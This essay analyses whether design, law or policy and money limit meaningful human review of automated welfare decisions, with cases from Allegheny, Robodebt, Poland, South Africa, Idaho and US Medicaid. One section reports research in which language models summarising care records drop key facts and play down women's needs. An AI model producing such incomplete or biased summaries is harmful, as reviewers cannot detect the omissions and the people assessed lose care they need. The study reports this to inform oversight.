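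After the launch, a technical fault caused errors in some of the model's inputs, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores shown with those the model should have produced. They found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

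This is strong evidence that people in such jobs don't simply follow the number. The fault hadn't changed what callers told the screeners, so they had other information to go on. But "less likely" could still mean that many errors got through. Because the fault was an accident, the researchers could observe real decisions but couldn't compare one screen or procedure with another, so the study can't show which part of the arrangement helped.

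Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, analysed four years of screening decisions in the county and interviewed screeners. They calculated that if the county had followed the score alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose referrals led to an investigation would have been 20 percentage points, compared with 9 points when screeners made the decisions. The screeners said they looked at the family's situation as a whole and adjusted for what they thought the tool got wrong.

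The comparison is with a system the county never ran, and county officials objected at the time that the comparison was hypothetical. It doesn't show that the gap was smaller than it would have been without any tool. A smaller gap also doesn't mean the decisions were more accurate, and the study's findings on accuracy were less clear-cut. Even so, the screeners did not just pass on the model's disparities, as they would have by confirming every score.

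Some of the same researchers conducted interviews for *Improving Human–AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) and found that screeners' reliance on the tool depended on their knowledge of the case and their beliefs about what the model could do, but also on pressure from the organisation. A well-designed interface would help screeners understand the tool but do little about the pressure.

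The county replaced the tool's original model in late 2018. It was still using the tool in January 2023, when the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining concerns about discrimination against families with disabilities. Oregon had stopped using a similar tool the year before.

### When a language model writes the case notes

The Allegheny screeners could compare the score with an allegation they had received independently of it. Reviewers can lose that check when agencies use language models to transcribe visits, draft case notes or summarise long files, because the reviewers then see only what the model kept.

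Suppose Margaret tells her assessor, "I'm all right this morning, but on Tuesday I couldn't get across the room." The recording captures the whole sentence, but the model summarises it as Margaret "is able to move around her home". The assessor glances at the summary and moves on, and the questionnaire gets one point for mobility. A supervisor who later reviews the eight hours will find a consistent file. Even if she records her own judgement first, studies the reasons for the score and spends an hour on the case, she will have no grounds to change it.

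An invented statement is easier to catch than an omission, at least for someone who was in the room. The assessor has to remember the sentence about Tuesday to notice that it is missing, and she may be reading the summary at the end of a day with five other visits.

Differences between summaries are even harder to see. For *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority, made a second version of each with the gender changed, and had language models summarise both. With Gemma, a Google model released in 2024, summaries of the male versions focused more on physical and mental health problems, while those of the female versions more often played down the person's needs. In one pair, the man was described as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, while the woman, whose record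 was otherwise identical, was described as managing independently despite her limitations. Rickman found no such differences with Llama 3, a Meta model released the same year.

He measured the wording of summaries, not the care that people received, and both models are now old. The method is still useful because each summary in a pair is plausible on its own, so a reviewer who reads only one can't detect this kind of bias. To find it, an agency has to run swapped records through the model before staff start using it, and again whenever the supplier changes it.

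Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban's advice to show staff the raw data is especially relevant here. A summary could link each statement to the passage in the recording or file that supports it, so that staff could quickly check for invented statements. Links don't reveal omissions, but the assessor could look for those by writing down the three or four most important facts before she opens the draft, or by reading the summary back to Margaret and asking what is missing. Both take time, and agencies usually buy these tools to save time.

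### Whether time and authority count as design

Critics of the design view think reviewers first need the authority to override a decision. A better screen would not have helped the Polish clerks whose managers forbade overrides, or Australian home care assessors after the government took away their power to override the result.

Reviewers' motives can also undermine good design. The EDPS reports a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which tested decision-support software with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from a system built to reduce bias, and others from one without that protection. The researchers found that participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and that they tended to put their company's interests first. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the hypothetical example of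 an insurance intermediary that tells its assessors not to decide in policyholders' favour too often. If those assessors had a clearer view of each claim, they might just become better at finding reasons to refuse it.

Defenders of the design view can reply that workload and limits on authority are choices, just like the layout of the screen. The guidance partly supports them. The Dutch draft treats workload and authority as parts of the review process, alongside its chapter on technology. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), which announces the final version, says both time pressure and an unclear system can affect a decision. The EDPS likewise calls for fair working conditions and enough time. It also objects to blaming the operator when something goes wrong, because investigators should ask why the system gave one person more alerts than they could handle.

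Treating staffing budgets and legal powers as part of design is sensible advice for an agency setting up a new programme. But it makes design the limit in every case, so the claim no longer helps anyone decide what to fix. It is more useful to ask who can make each change. A software team can alter the order of information in a few weeks. A manager can drop a daily target, but if the target exists because the agency has 50 reviewers for a million decisions, somebody has to pay for more reviewers or accept fewer reviews. If regulations forbid overrides, the agency's designers can't restore them.

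In this narrower sense, the design view is most convincing where reviewers can change a result and have enough time to read the file but still miss errors. The invented agency is roughly in that position. If a better screen and better training raised the detection rate from 70 to 80 per cent, its reviewers would catch 2,400 more errors a year in the same number of hours.

But even perfect reviewers with a perfect screen would catch only the errors that reach them, which were 60 per cent of the total, or 40 per cent after the caseload doubled. Better flags would raise that share, and choosing them is a matter of design. To send Margaret's case to a reviewer, though, the designers would need a flag that picks out eight ordinary points on an ordinary form.

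## The view that law is the limit

People who regard law as the main limit on human review disagree about what is wrong with the law. Some think it requires too little, because a decision can fall outside the rules on automation if an official signs whatever the software produces. Others think it requires human review where there are too many cases for that review to be more than a formality, or that it leaves agencies unsure how much review is enough.

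Margaret's assessor, who confirmed eight hours of care with one click, illustrates both complaints. Counting that click as human involvement would deny Margaret protections she would have had if the software had acted alone. Otherwise, the agency must arrange a proper judgement in every case, including the many in which eight hours is obviously right. At 45 minutes a case, the invented agency with a million decisions would need 750,000 reviewer hours a year, or about 500 people instead of 50. If a parliament required this without funding it, reviewers would probably keep confirming decisions with one click.

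### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect. Refusing someone a benefit has such an effect. An organisation may fully automate these decisions only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and protects the person's interests. Decisions that use health data need explicit consent or a substantial public interest. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

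Welfare agencies mostly rely on the exception for decisions that a law authorises. That exception allows a parliament to permit full automation if it also provides safeguards. Article 22 covers simple rules as well as machine learning, so Margaret's points table could fall under it.

All of this applies only if no person takes a real part in the decision. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, says that under European guidelines the person's involvement must be more than a "token gesture", and the person must have the authority and competence to change the result.

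In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the EU's Court of Justice ruled out another way of avoiding the article. A bank had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA sent it OQ's poor credit score. When OQ asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave only general information, treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision.

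If the court had accepted that argument, OQ would have had no way to get the score explained, because the bank hadn't calculated it and the agency, which could explain it, claimed to have decided nothing. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the court saw a risk of companies circumventing Article 22 in this way. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and noted that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even when the person doesn't invoke it.

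The ruling binds courts across the EU, and its reasoning applies beyond loans. In a letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025), the Dutch justice ministry concluded that human intervention must be meaningful when software selects cases for checks. The person handling a case must therefore be able to judge whether the software was right to select it. The ministry wrote that this requires knowing how the automated process works and how it influences the final decision.

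This is hard to reconcile with the DWP's practice of not telling employees that a model referred a case. The practice should protect them from anchoring, but a Dutch agency that copied it might fail the ministry's test. On the other hand, an employee who never sees a score can hardly draw strongly on it. Keeping employees independent of the software conflicts with making sure they know about it, and an agency could reasonably be unsure which matters more.

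The ruling also sets no numerical threshold for "draws strongly". If officials follow 97 per cent of a model's recommendations to refuse, that figure alone can't show whether they are drawing strongly on it, and the ruling doesn't require an agency to find out by planting errors or re-examining a sample.

An Austrian court gave more practical guidance in 2025, in a case about software for sorting jobseekers. According to Shoosmiths, the court looked at whether advisers were trained to make independent assessments, whether they routinely scrutinised results and discussed them with the person, and whether the person could get an independent review. It also considered record keeping and the moderation of decisions. These factors help an agency that wants to comply, but are less help to a jobseeker whose adviser has attended the training and still accepts every result.

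### The AI Act

Annex III, point 5(a), of the EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 state that human involvement doesn't remove that status, because it doesn't change what the system is for.

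The act divides responsibility for review between two organisations. Article 14 requires the provider, which develops the system, to design it so that a person can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, which in welfare is usually the agency, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them.

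A provider could therefore supply a clear screen with a working override button, and the agency could give each reviewer 30 seconds to use it. "Support" might be read to include enough time, but the act sets no minimum. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, criticise how the act splits oversight duties between providers and deployers. They also find that the act lacks provisions on organisation-level oversight and on how long human oversight should last.

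The act also leaves out much of the software that causes disputes in welfare. Its definition of AI isn't meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. Margaret's points table would probably fall outside it, while a machine-learning model that produced the same eight hours would be high-risk, even though the harm to her would be identical.

None of the high-risk duties apply to public benefits yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law that the EU published on 24 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and guidance. The same law weakened a duty to train staff, so organisations must now support their employees' understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. It will be some time before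 anyone can measure whether Article 14 makes reviewers better at their work.

### The UK moves review to the end

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU and then rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Shoosmiths note that the old version gave organisations an incentive to involve a person before the decision was made, because the restrictions then no longer applied. The incentive was the same whether that person improved decisions or only slowed them down, as long as their part looked substantial enough.

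The new rules, which took effect in February 2026, largely remove the older restrictions on fully automated decisions. A public body may now make a significant decision by software alone if it needs to do so for a task in the public interest and the decision doesn't use sensitive data, such as data about health. It must still explain the decision and let the person give their view, contest the result and have a human intervene. The older restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data. An agency that set Margaret's hours from her Parkinson's diagnosis would still need either a specific legal basis for full automation or a person with a real part in the decision.

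The act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can specify by regulation what does and doesn't count as meaningful. They could end agencies' uncertainty by requiring, for example, that a reviewer has read the file, but they could also declare a very brief check sufficient.

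Supporters of such a change can argue that a real review for people who ask is better than a reviewer's signature on every decision. If 5 per cent of claimants at the invented agency contested their decisions, its reviewers would have 90 minutes for each of the 50,000 cases. But many people don't know when a decision is wrong, so they don't contest it. Margaret probably wouldn't, because she has never seen the table that would have given her fourteen hours. If the contested cases contained 10 per cent of the agency's 40,000 errors, even perfect reviewers would correct only 4,000. The same staff caught 16,800 when software flagged cases for them.

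### New Zealand permits almost any automation

New Zealand went further when its parliament passed the *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) on 29 May 2026. The bill became law on 4 June and took effect on 1 July, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law*. Previously, the Ministry of Social Development could automate only particular processes. According to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026), it can now approve software, with safeguards, to "make any decision, exercise any power, comply with any obligation" under provisions the law specifies. The ministry said the changes wouldn't involve generative AI.

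Louise Upston, the minister responsible, made the government's case in the National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026). She argued that a ministry making millions of decisions a year should make them efficiently and consistently, and noted that the law leaves eligibility unchanged. She is clearly right about some of those decisions, where having a caseworker approve the result instead would add very little. For example, the ministry must check most benefits at least once a year, and the software will continue a payment at its current rate when the recipient confirms that the ministry's information is correct.

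The software will also suspend payments when people don't reply in time. According to the Ministry of Social Development's *Departmental Disclosure Statement* (2026), they will get at least 20 working days' notice where practicable. After eight weeks without a reply, the ministry cancels most benefits, although pensioners have two years. Establishing that a reply hasn't arrived takes no judgement, but somebody might want to find out whether the recipient is in hospital.

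Staff do have to look at certain cases before a payment continues, including those of people who have reported no change in their housing costs, disability costs or income for three years. The ministry thus uses caseworkers partly to look for people who may be receiving too much, while software stops payments to people who haven't answered. This is close to the reverse of an arrangement in which software may approve claims but not refuse them.

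In April 2025 the ministry told RNZ (2025) that it didn't automate decisions about sanctions or failures to meet obligations, and didn't plan to. The new power is so broad that such restraint may now depend more on the ministry's policy than on statute. The law strengthens the safeguards by setting out what the ministry's automation standard must consider and requiring the ministry to consult the Human Rights Commissioner. The Privacy Commissioner's office supported those changes but remained concerned about the general power. The government passed the bill under urgency and skipped the select committee stage, so Parliament didn't hear from the public on the new power or the safeguards.

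### A South African appeal that allowed no new evidence

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to working-age adults with almost no income. People apply online, and the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) then compares their details with government databases and checks their bank accounts automatically. Anyone with more than R624 coming in is ineligible. Daily Maverick's *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (2026) gives the example of an unemployed applicant whose relatives send money for an aunt's funeral. The application fails because the check counts the deposit as income.

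Appeals went to an independent tribunal, so the system did include human reviewers. But Regulation 6(c) barred applicants from submitting evidence that they hadn't given SASSA when they applied, and the online form had no place for extra evidence. The tribunal would therefore see the same deposit, but no evidence of the funeral that explained it. Its members couldn't have learned where the money came from, even with more time, better training or a clearer screen.

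In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found this restriction unconstitutional in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). The state had conceded during the case that the appeal was too narrow. Judge Leonard Twala also struck down the rules that authorised the database and bank checks. He held that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means regular money they have a legal right to. A check that adds up deposits can't apply those definitions, because the total doesn't show why anyone paid the money.

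The Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable way to test the means of so many people, and argued that a broader appeal would correct its mistakes. The argument is reasonable for a programme that received about 14 million applications in March 2023. When the judge dealt with the online form, he answered that an appeal takes too long for people who depend on the grant for food.

The numbers are less clear than campaigners suggest. After new rules took effect in April 2022, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million in a month. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the fall to the stricter digital process. But the immediate drop came from a fall in applications, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million. SASSA approved about 69 per cent in both months. The government had also lowered the income threshold. By March 2023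 the share approved had fallen to 59 per cent, which could reflect stricter checks or a different group of applicants.

The evidence about appeals fits the legal explanation better. According to Roberts (2026), the organisations that brought the case told the Supreme Court of Appeal that the tribunal rejected 99 per cent of appeals and that the database checks had a 33 per cent error rate. Those figures come from one side of the case, but a tribunal that is not allowed to consider new evidence would probably reject nearly every appeal.

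The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by late November. South African law normally suspends an order while an appeal is pending, so the High Court's ruling has changed little so far for the roughly 8 million people who receive the grant or for those whom the checks exclude. The government has extended the grant until March 2028, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

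### Due process in Idaho

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. But the Constitution forbids states from taking a person's property without due process of law, and courts treat benefits that someone already qualifies for as a kind of property. In K.W. v. Armstrong, a class action that began in 2012, about 4,000 people with developmental disabilities used this rule to challenge Idaho's Medicaid programme.

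The programme assessed each person's needs and used a statistical formula to convert the results into a yearly care budget. When it cut budgets, its notices didn't properly explain why, and the state at first refused to disclose the formula, which it called a trade secret. In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld an order against the cuts because the notices were inadequate.

In 2016 a district judge examined the formula itself and held that it was too unreliable to satisfy due process. Richard Eppink, who worked on the case as a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, later said the state had discarded about two-thirds of its historical records because of errors and built the formula on the rest.

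A right to human intervention wouldn't necessarily have given the Idaho claimants what they won. They already had hearings, but a hearing officer who couldn't examine the formula had little reason to depart from its result. Due process also applies to simpler software as well as to AI. However, the claimants needed lawyers, experts and several years to enforce it. In January 2017 the court approved a settlement that required Idaho to develop a new way of setting budgets, and the state was still working on one years later.

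### When software ignores the law

The most direct objection to the legal view is that passing a law doesn't ensure it is carried out. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework tracks whether unemployed people meet conditions such as applying for jobs and attending appointments, and penalises those who don't. From April 2022, the law required decision-makers to use discretion before cancelling a payment for failing to meet these conditions, but the system kept cancelling payments without that discretion.

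In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that 964 people had lost their payments unlawfully between April 2022 and July 2024. Parliament had given claimants the right that advocates elsewhere are still campaigning for, but it made no difference to these people for more than two years because nobody changed the software or assigned staff to consider each case.

Economic Justice Australia, an advocacy organisation, estimates that about 310,000 cancellations between 2020 and 2024 were unlawful, according to The Point (2026). That estimate covers a longer period and must be based on a much broader view of what was unlawful, so it doesn't show that the Ombudsman miscounted.

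Defenders of the legal view can reply that the Ombudsman could call the cancellations unlawful only because the duty existed. If the statute had ordered officials to cancel a payment after every such failure, the software would have been applying it correctly. An investigator might have called the results harsh, but the department could have answered that it was following the law. Australia's home care rules later imposed a similar requirement when they withdrew assessors' power to override the calculated result.

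The duty also gave the employment department a reason to act before the Ombudsman reported. In DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025), the department's head said that over the previous year she had paused all reductions and cancellations for failures of this kind because of concerns that the system wasn't operating lawfully, and that she wouldn't resume them until the department could clearly show that the process was lawful.

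By the time of the Ombudsman's second report, the government had repaid 604 people a total of A$872,964, or about A$1,445 each, but the Ombudsman found the government's approach to redress unfair. The government then announced A$44 million, largely for human decision-makers who are to consider each person's circumstances before reducing or cancelling a payment.

This money doesn't affect the framework's most common penalty, payment suspension. The Point reports that jobseekers receive around 2.7 million suspension notices a year. Jeremy Poxon of the Antipoverty Centre, a campaign group, said that more government staff would make "zero difference" to people whose payments outsourced employment companies put on hold. The Ombudsman was also concerned by how often officials overturned those companies' decisions. A law could require a person to consider every suspension first, but at 45 minutes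 each that would take about 1,350 full-time reviewers.

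## The view that policy and money are the limit

Someone would have to pay those 1,350 reviewers, decide how many suspensions each should review per day, and accept the result when they decide in a jobseeker's favour. People who think policy and money are the main limit believe that ministers and managers largely determine the quality of review through decisions like these, before any reviewer opens a file.

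Suppose Margaret's assessor has a good screen, a legal right to override the eight hours and a thorough knowledge of Parkinson's disease. But the assessor's manager expects twelve assessments a day and wants a written justification whenever she raises somebody's hours, though not when she confirms them. She will probably object only in a few outrageous cases.

Governments also often automate to save money on staff who would check claims or on the payments those staff would approve. Cutting staff leaves fewer people to review decisions, but cutting payments creates a deeper conflict because every correction in a claimant's favour reduces the saving. The incentive can be explicit, as with contractors who earn a share of the spending they prevent, or come from a budget decision, as with Australia's home care assessment tool.

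### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used tax records to claim that people on benefits had received too much. It lasted more than three years before a court found it unlawful in November 2019. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, describes it as little more than the full automation of an existing process. Centrelink, the benefits agency, already compared its records with the tax office's, and staff investigated the mismatches. Carney, an emeritus law professor, gave evidence to the Royal Commission, the public inquiry that reported on the scheme in 2023.

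Centrelink calculates benefits by the fortnight, so it needs a person's income for each one. Robodebt instead took the person's income for a longer period, typically a year, and averaged it across the fortnights. If the average was higher than the person had declared, the system treated the difference as a sign of overpayment. The person then had to prove that they owed nothing, although the government should have had to prove the debt. The government also withdrew the staff who had investigated mismatches, and people had to deal with an online system.

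In a simplified example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight. Claimants can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any of it, and lose 50 cents of benefit for every dollar they earn above that. Daniel, an invented claimant, earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims nothing. He then loses his job. For the other 13 fortnights, he receives the full A$500 and correctly reports no earnings.

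His income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The benefit for someone who really earned that much in a fortnight would be:

A$500 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$50

The software concludes that Daniel received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, and he gets a demand for A$5,850. He owes nothing.

Someone else might have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, hidden it while claiming, and really owed A$5,850. Both people would have the same annual earnings. Telling them apart requires checking payslips or bank statements, and Robodebt left that to Daniel. According to Carney, the departments already held data showing that claimants' incomes were often uneven.

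Robodebt raised 20,000 debts a week, about as many as staff had raised by hand in a year. According to Royal Commission figures reported by Carney, 794,000 debts against 526,000 people had no legal basis. The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, and a further settlement, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026, brought the total to A$2.4 billion.

The government could have afforded to keep the checks, so the cost of wages doesn't explain why it removed them. If an employee had spent a full day on each of the 794,000 debts, the work would have taken about 3,700 staff-years. Assuming each staff-year cost A$150,000, the total would have been roughly A$560 million, while the government expected the scheme to save A$4 billion or more. But staff would have found that people like Daniel owed nothing, and much of the expected saving would have disappeared.

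A few debts did get a proper review. Carney calculates that one in 2,000 reached the external tribunal, which implies about 400 cases. Claimants first had to go through two internal reviews, and the department often avoided making the formal decision they needed in order to appeal. About 210 tribunal decisions went against the scheme. The tribunal members had the authority and information that meaningful review requires, and they decided correctly.

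The government didn't appeal any of these decisions. First-level hearings and reasons were private, whereas an appeal would have led to a public ruling that the government might have had to apply to everyone. The Royal Commission found that the government had avoided appeals for this reason. Claimants who won no longer owed the debt, but Centrelink kept sending demands to everyone else.

People who consider law the main limit can also cite Robodebt, because a court ended it. But the government had kept the scheme running despite earlier private rulings to the same effect, which weakens their case. Still, a public ruling did stop it, which suggests that legal limits can restrain even a government with billions at stake if it cannot keep its defeats private.

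### What Australia has changed since

Carney tests the reforms by imagining a new scheme with every feature of Robodebt except its illegality. He thinks individuals would now fare better. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in 2024, can publish anonymised reasons for important decisions, so the government can no longer count on keeping those decisions quiet. The tribunal's president can also refer a recurring problem to the department responsible, which then has three months to report what it has done but doesn't have to fix the problem.

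Some evidence suggests that officials have become more responsive. After a 2024 tribunal ruling on how Centrelink's systems assigned earnings to fortnights, the department suspended recovery of the affected debts fairly quickly. The tribunal made the issue its first referral of a recurring problem, but the Administrative Review Council, which can inquire into such problems, declined to investigate.

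Carney is much less hopeful about the causes of such schemes. He draws on Jacob Priergaard's research, which traces Robodebt partly to how Australia makes its budget. Cabinet expects departments to find savings. The department that delivered welfare services did not set the policy, so it could save money mainly by making the service cheaper or enforcing the rules more strictly. Robodebt was meant to do both. The reforms have not changed this arrangement. The government also rejected the Royal Commission's recommendation to end the automatic exemption of cabinet documents from freedom of information, so it could still keep the details of a new scheme secret.

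Services Australia, the agency that includes Centrelink, promises to consult people before it introduces automation. Carney doesn't expect this to happen with measures meant to produce large savings, because governments don't publicise them before the budget. He suggests starting them as trials, on the understanding that the finance department may have to accept much smaller savings. That would deal with the conflict directly, but ministers would have to announce a saving and then let public servants give some of it up. In July 2026 the government promised a framework for automated decisions across federal agencies, but Carney finds too little detail in it to be optimistic.

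### Reviewers in Poland and the Netherlands

Poland's job centres used profiling software that scored each unemployed person on 24 questions. A counsellor entered many of the answers during an interview, and clerks could overrule the software. Each answer earned 0 to 8 points, with more points for answers thought to indicate poorer job prospects. For example, a person who said that the job centre should find them work got 7 points.

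Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* that a person's total points determined their profile. People with up to 22 points went into the first profile, those with 23 to 59 into the second, and those with 60 or more into the third. Women received one point automatically, so a man with 59 points would be in the second profile, while a woman who gave the same answers would be in the third.

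The second profile offered the widest choice of training and other support. People in the third profile were in practice shut out of most programmes, which Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reported that a third of unemployed people were in this group and that the rules made profiles difficult to change.

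AlgorithmWatch cites an official evaluation in which 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Yet the early override rate was just under 1 in 100, which is hard to explain by trust in the software.

Some clients may not have wanted to change their profile, because people in the third profile kept free health insurance without having to look for work. A counsellor could also have avoided an unwelcome result by choosing different answers during the interview, which wouldn't have counted as an override. The override rate therefore doesn't show how many people wanted a different profile but didn't get one.

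Money probably mattered too. In 2011, before the reform, fewer than 13 per cent of registered unemployed people took part in a programme, although around 90 per cent belonged to groups with legal priority. The labour ministry found it politically and economically difficult to get more funding, and introduced profiling to control how job centres distributed the places they had. A counsellor who moved somebody from the third profile to the second gave them the right to apply for a programme, but there might be no place on it.

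Sztandar-Sztanderska later used the Polish case to develop a framework for studying oversight by frontline staff. The framework groups the influences on these staff into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The shortage of places and the rules on changing a profile would come under policy, while lack of time and managers who discouraged overrides would come under organisation. Professionalism might include whether counsellors see themselves as advisers or registrars, and technology might include whether they can see how the points add up.

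In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, reviewers lacked both information and discretion. The tax authority, which paid the benefit, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. A predictive model flagged high-risk applications for employees to check, but the employees could not see the reasons for a score and had little to weigh against it. Under a strict reading of the law, parents could also have to repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake. Better information and a milder rule would both have helped, so policy was not the only limit. But politicians had pressed for a hard line on fraud. Citing Maarten Bouwmeester, who has studied the affair, Carney lists political pressure for stricter welfare conditions as one reason the usual safeguards fail against automated welfare systems.

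### Medicaid work requirements

The United States will soon check the work records of millions of people on Medicaid. From 1 January 2027, many adults aged 19 to 64 will have to spend 80 hours a month in work, education, a work programme or community service to qualify, according to Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule on Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026). KFF's *The Medical Frailty Exemption from Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026) reports that 44 states must apply the requirement. Nebraska chose to start on 1 May 2026, according to NTD's *CMS Releases Medicaid Work Requirement Guidance for States* (2026).

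The requirement mainly applies to people who qualify through the Affordable Care Act's expansion of Medicaid. Families USA's *Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the income limit as $22,025 for a single person. Roughly 20 million people were in this group when Congress passed the law in 2025. The law also requires states to renew their eligibility every six months, which could mean around 40 million checks a year. Some people are exempt, including those who are pregnant, disabled or "medically frail", but states still have to establish that an exemption applies.

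States will leave much of this to software. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), they must build, among other things, systems for ex parte review, in which the state checks information it can obtain without asking the person. They must also draw up lists of diagnosis codes so that software can exempt a person whose medical records contain a listed code.

Suppose a warehouse worker has multiple sclerosis but hasn't seen a doctor in a year. Her employer's records show that she worked 60 hours last month, and her recent medical records contain no code on the list. The software finds neither enough work nor an exemption. A caseworker who called her could probably find out what was wrong and tell her which document to send.

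Before ending her coverage, the state must send her a notice, give her 30 days to respond and consider whether she qualifies for Medicaid in another way. She can also ask for a hearing. None of these protections clearly requires a caseworker to phone her or read her file while she is still covered. If she doesn't understand the notice, software may be able to end her coverage without a caseworker reviewing her case.

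If software settled 90 per cent of the 40 million checks, people would have to handle the other 4 million. At 45 minutes each, that would take about 2,000 full-time caseworkers nationwide, which seems feasible. If software settled only 70 per cent, states would need about 6,000. A state can't know in advance how well its data will match, so a sensible staffing plan would include a reserve of trained people, or a rule that coverage continues while a case waits for a caseworker.

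The published cost estimate provides little information about such a reserve. Mondaq's *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule Imposing Medicaid Work Requirements for Expansion Populations* (2026) puts the average cost at $15 million per state, including eligibility systems, verification infrastructure and notices. Most of that is for setup, while caseworkers must be paid every year.

States also have little time to prepare, because the federal Medicaid agency published its detailed rule on 1 June 2026, seven months before the deadline. According to Becker's *CMS' Medicaid work rules* (2026), the rule took effect on 31 July, the day public comments were due. States that can't be ready in time may ask for a limited exemption if they have made a good-faith effort.

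A federal study reported by NTD projects that the requirements could lift up to 2.9 million people out of poverty, depending partly on whether jobs are available. The Congressional Budget Office, however, expects no meaningful increase in employment among people on Medicaid. KFF's *CMS Requires More Restrictive Definition of Medical Frailty* (2026) reports that most adults on Medicaid already work or face barriers to work.

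If the budget office is right, the savings will come largely from people losing coverage, so a caseworker who finds an exemption will reduce the savings. Hospitals warn that some eligible patients will lose coverage, though hospitals have a financial interest because they treat people who can't pay. The conflict between saving money and reviewing cases carefully is weaker than it was in Robodebt, because the federal government pays 90 per cent of the cost of covering this group and a state gains relatively little when it removes someone. But states also gain little from spending their own money on careful checks.

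### Whether more staff would help

An agency could hire another 50 reviewers and find that they confirm decisions as quickly as the first 50. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research on how this habit forms. People who received direct answers from a system came to rely on it more over time, and then had trouble noticing even obvious errors. HMRC's child benefit checks went badly wrong even though the Treasury had funded recruitment.

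Automation can also give reviewers more time. Suppose software took over simple cases that made up a third of the invented agency's 100,000 reviews, freeing 25,000 of its 75,000 reviewer hours. The agency could then spend 67 minutes on each remaining case instead of 45. Margaret would be better off if her assessor spent the extra 22 minutes on her case rather than on checking that other people's forms were complete.

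People who put policy first can accept all of this. With the same software, the agency could instead cut 17 of its 50 posts and keep reviews at 45 minutes. If it justified the purchase by promising to save on wages, it will have to cut the posts. In this example, the budget determines whether claimants get the better review that the software makes possible.

It is also uncertain how often automation saves any time. *Algorithmic Profiling in Public Employment Services* (Sirman-Winkler, Szafran and Wang, 2024), a draft review of nine qualitative studies from Europe, concludes that profiling increased the administrative burden, although efficiency was one of the main reasons for introducing it. Qualitative studies can't measure how many hours job centres gained or lost overall. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on welfare automation, notes that new systems often change caseworkers' tasks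 and responsibilities. Counsellors may save time on judging a case but spend it typing answers for the software.

Spatola partly blames the workplace when reviewers confirm every decision, because relying on the system becomes rational when they are short of time, have productivity targets to meet and see their superiors approve of it. New reviewers with the same targets would have the same reasons to confirm. An agency that wants reviewers to behave differently has to change the targets as well as the headcount, and stop expecting an explanation for every override.

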